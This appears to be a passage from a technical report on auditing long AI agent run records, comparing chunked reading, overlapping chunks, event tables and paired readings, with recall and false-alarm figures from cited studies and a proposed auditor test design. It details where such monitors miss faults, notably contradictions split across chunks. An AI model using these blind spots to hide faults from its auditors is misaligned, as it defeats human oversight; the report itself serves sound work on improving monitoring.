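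Chunks work well for finding local faults, such as a dangerous command or a misread error message, because the auditor has only 20 steps to consider at a time. They work much worse for finding contradictions, because the two conflicting events can fall in different chunks. Two events five steps apart share a chunk about 76% of the time, and two events 20 or more steps apart never do.

If a step contradicts the task's instructions, an auditor can catch it by reading those instructions with every chunk, without finding a second event to compare. In Qi and colleagues' coding runs, 73.4% of decisive errors conflicted with the task and 24.1% with earlier events. In customer service runs, the shares were 52.4% and 46.3%. Repeating the instructions should therefore help with more than half of the decisive errors in both settings, though this is inferred from the counts, not measured.

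Overlapping the chunks by half means reading 39 chunks, or 780 steps in total. Any two events up to 10 steps apart then appear together, which prevents faults from being lost at the edge of a chunk. But the share of all pairs that appear together rises only to 7.1%.

To see every pair, the auditor can read each chunk alongside every other chunk. With 20 chunks, this takes 190 readings of 40 steps each, which total 19 times the length of the record. With four chunks of 100 steps, it takes six readings of 200 steps each, which total three times the length. Larger chunks require less reading but bring back the long inputs that chunks were meant to avoid.

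An event table often takes less compute. The auditor reads the record once and writes a line for each event, with the step number, the file or other object, and what the agent did or reported. At 30 tokens a line, 400 events take 12,000 tokens, so they fit in one short input. Sorting them by object reduces the work further. If the events concern 100 files, with four events each, only 600 pairs of events within the same file remain to compare.

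Like compaction, the table loses whatever its writer leaves out. If it captures each event 95% of the time, it will include both sides of a contradiction about 90% of the time. It also packs many similar lines together, which can make them easier to confuse. The auditor should therefore reread the original steps before it reports a fault.

Each extra reading adds another chance of a false alarm. The table below assumes a 1% chance per reading, though the chance is probably higher for longer readings.

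| Method | Steps read | Pairs seen together | Clean records with a false alarm | Basis for using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 400 | 100% | 1% | Measured, with low accuracy on long runs |
| 20 separate chunks | 400 | 4.8% | 18% | Inferred |
| 39 overlapping chunks | 780 | 7.1% | 32% | Inferred |
| 4 chunks, read in pairs | 1,200 | 100% | 6% | Inferred |
| 20 chunks, read in pairs | 7,600 | 100% | 85% | Inferred |
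| Event table, then original steps | 400, plus the table and rechecks | 100% of the events captured | Depends on the rechecks | Related methods measured, with mixed results |

An auditor that sees two steps together may not compare them. On LongRCA Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the decisive step in 7.6% of runs when it read the whole record at once. Zhang, Feng and colleagues raised this to 24.1% with a method that resembles an event table. It summarises segments of the record, uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps, retrieves their original text and compares it with earlier instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 30.0% on a sample of 200 runs. The researchers could not tell which part of the method was responsible, because removing any one part made a difference small enough to be due to chance.

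Qi and colleagues' method keeps the current step in full and shortens the more distant ones. On coding runs, it found 24.4% of decisive errors, compared with 17.4% for the best models that read the full run. That is a difference of six runs out of 86. On the much shorter customer-service runs, the gain was negligible.

A more structured table does not always help. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, which has a model write rules that a correct run should follow, checks every step against them, and gives the judge a log of the results. In Qi and colleagues' tests, AgentRx found only 5.8% of the decisive errors in coding runs, less than any of the models that read the run directly.

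For documents, a filter that uses little compute can reduce the number of passage pairs that need closer checking. *LegalWiz* (2025) screens pairs of legal passages with a small model and sends the likely contradictions and uncertain cases to a larger one. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) similarly labels defects in code review by first finding candidates in each round of changes and then tracking them across rounds.

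A second pass is useful only if it finds something different. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two calls to the same judge disagreed on only about 2% of runs, so repeating the call would rarely have changed the verdict. Code reviewers that choose what to read vary more from one pass to the next, so a second pass is more likely to help.

Changing the method can also help. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o read a whole log to name the agent at fault, then go through that agent's steps one by one. This found the decisive step in 12.3% of logs, compared with 4.4% for a single reading, but used about 149,000 tokens instead of 17,000. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) notes that a first pass over a short run already covers most of the evidence, so repeated searches should be more useful on long runs.

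### How to test an auditor

A test should show which faults an auditor misses and whether length or density is to blame. None of the studies above does this in full, so the following design is inferred from their gaps:

1. Collect real records that people have checked and found clean.
2. Make copies with one known fault each, covering all four kinds of audit question as well as omissions. Add some records with natural faults, because inserted ones may be easier to notice.
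3. Lengthen the records with repeated routine activity, for example to 100, 400 and 1,600 steps, and leave the fault and its evidence unchanged.
4. At each length, replace some of the routine activity with varied work. In separate copies, add errors that the agent repairs, to measure the effect of distractors.
5. For contradictions, vary the distance between the two events separately from the total length.
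6. Report recall and false alarms for each kind of fault under each condition, and count unfinished audits separately.

Some measurements support reporting each kind of fault separately. In the food-ordering system, the judge was best at catching faults visible in a single reply and caught almost none that depended on the whole conversation. An average over both kinds would hide this difference.

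The test also needs many examples of each kind of fault, because an auditor that finds all 60 examples of one kind could still have a true miss rate of about 5%. Using 60 examples for each combination of five kinds of fault, three lengths and two levels of density would require 1,800 faulty records, not counting any tests of distractors or distance.

False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose one record in 100 has a serious fault, and the auditor catches 80% of the faulty records but also flags 5% of the clean ones. Only about 14% of its flags will be correct, and people will have to check the false ones too.

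An audit report that finds no faults is more useful if it lists the kinds of fault the auditor looked for, the parts of the record it read, and its measured recall for each kind of fault in records of similar length and density. If the auditor read the record in 20 separate chunks, a finding of no contradictions is weak evidence, even if the auditor passed every needle test, because it could have missed contradictions between chunks.
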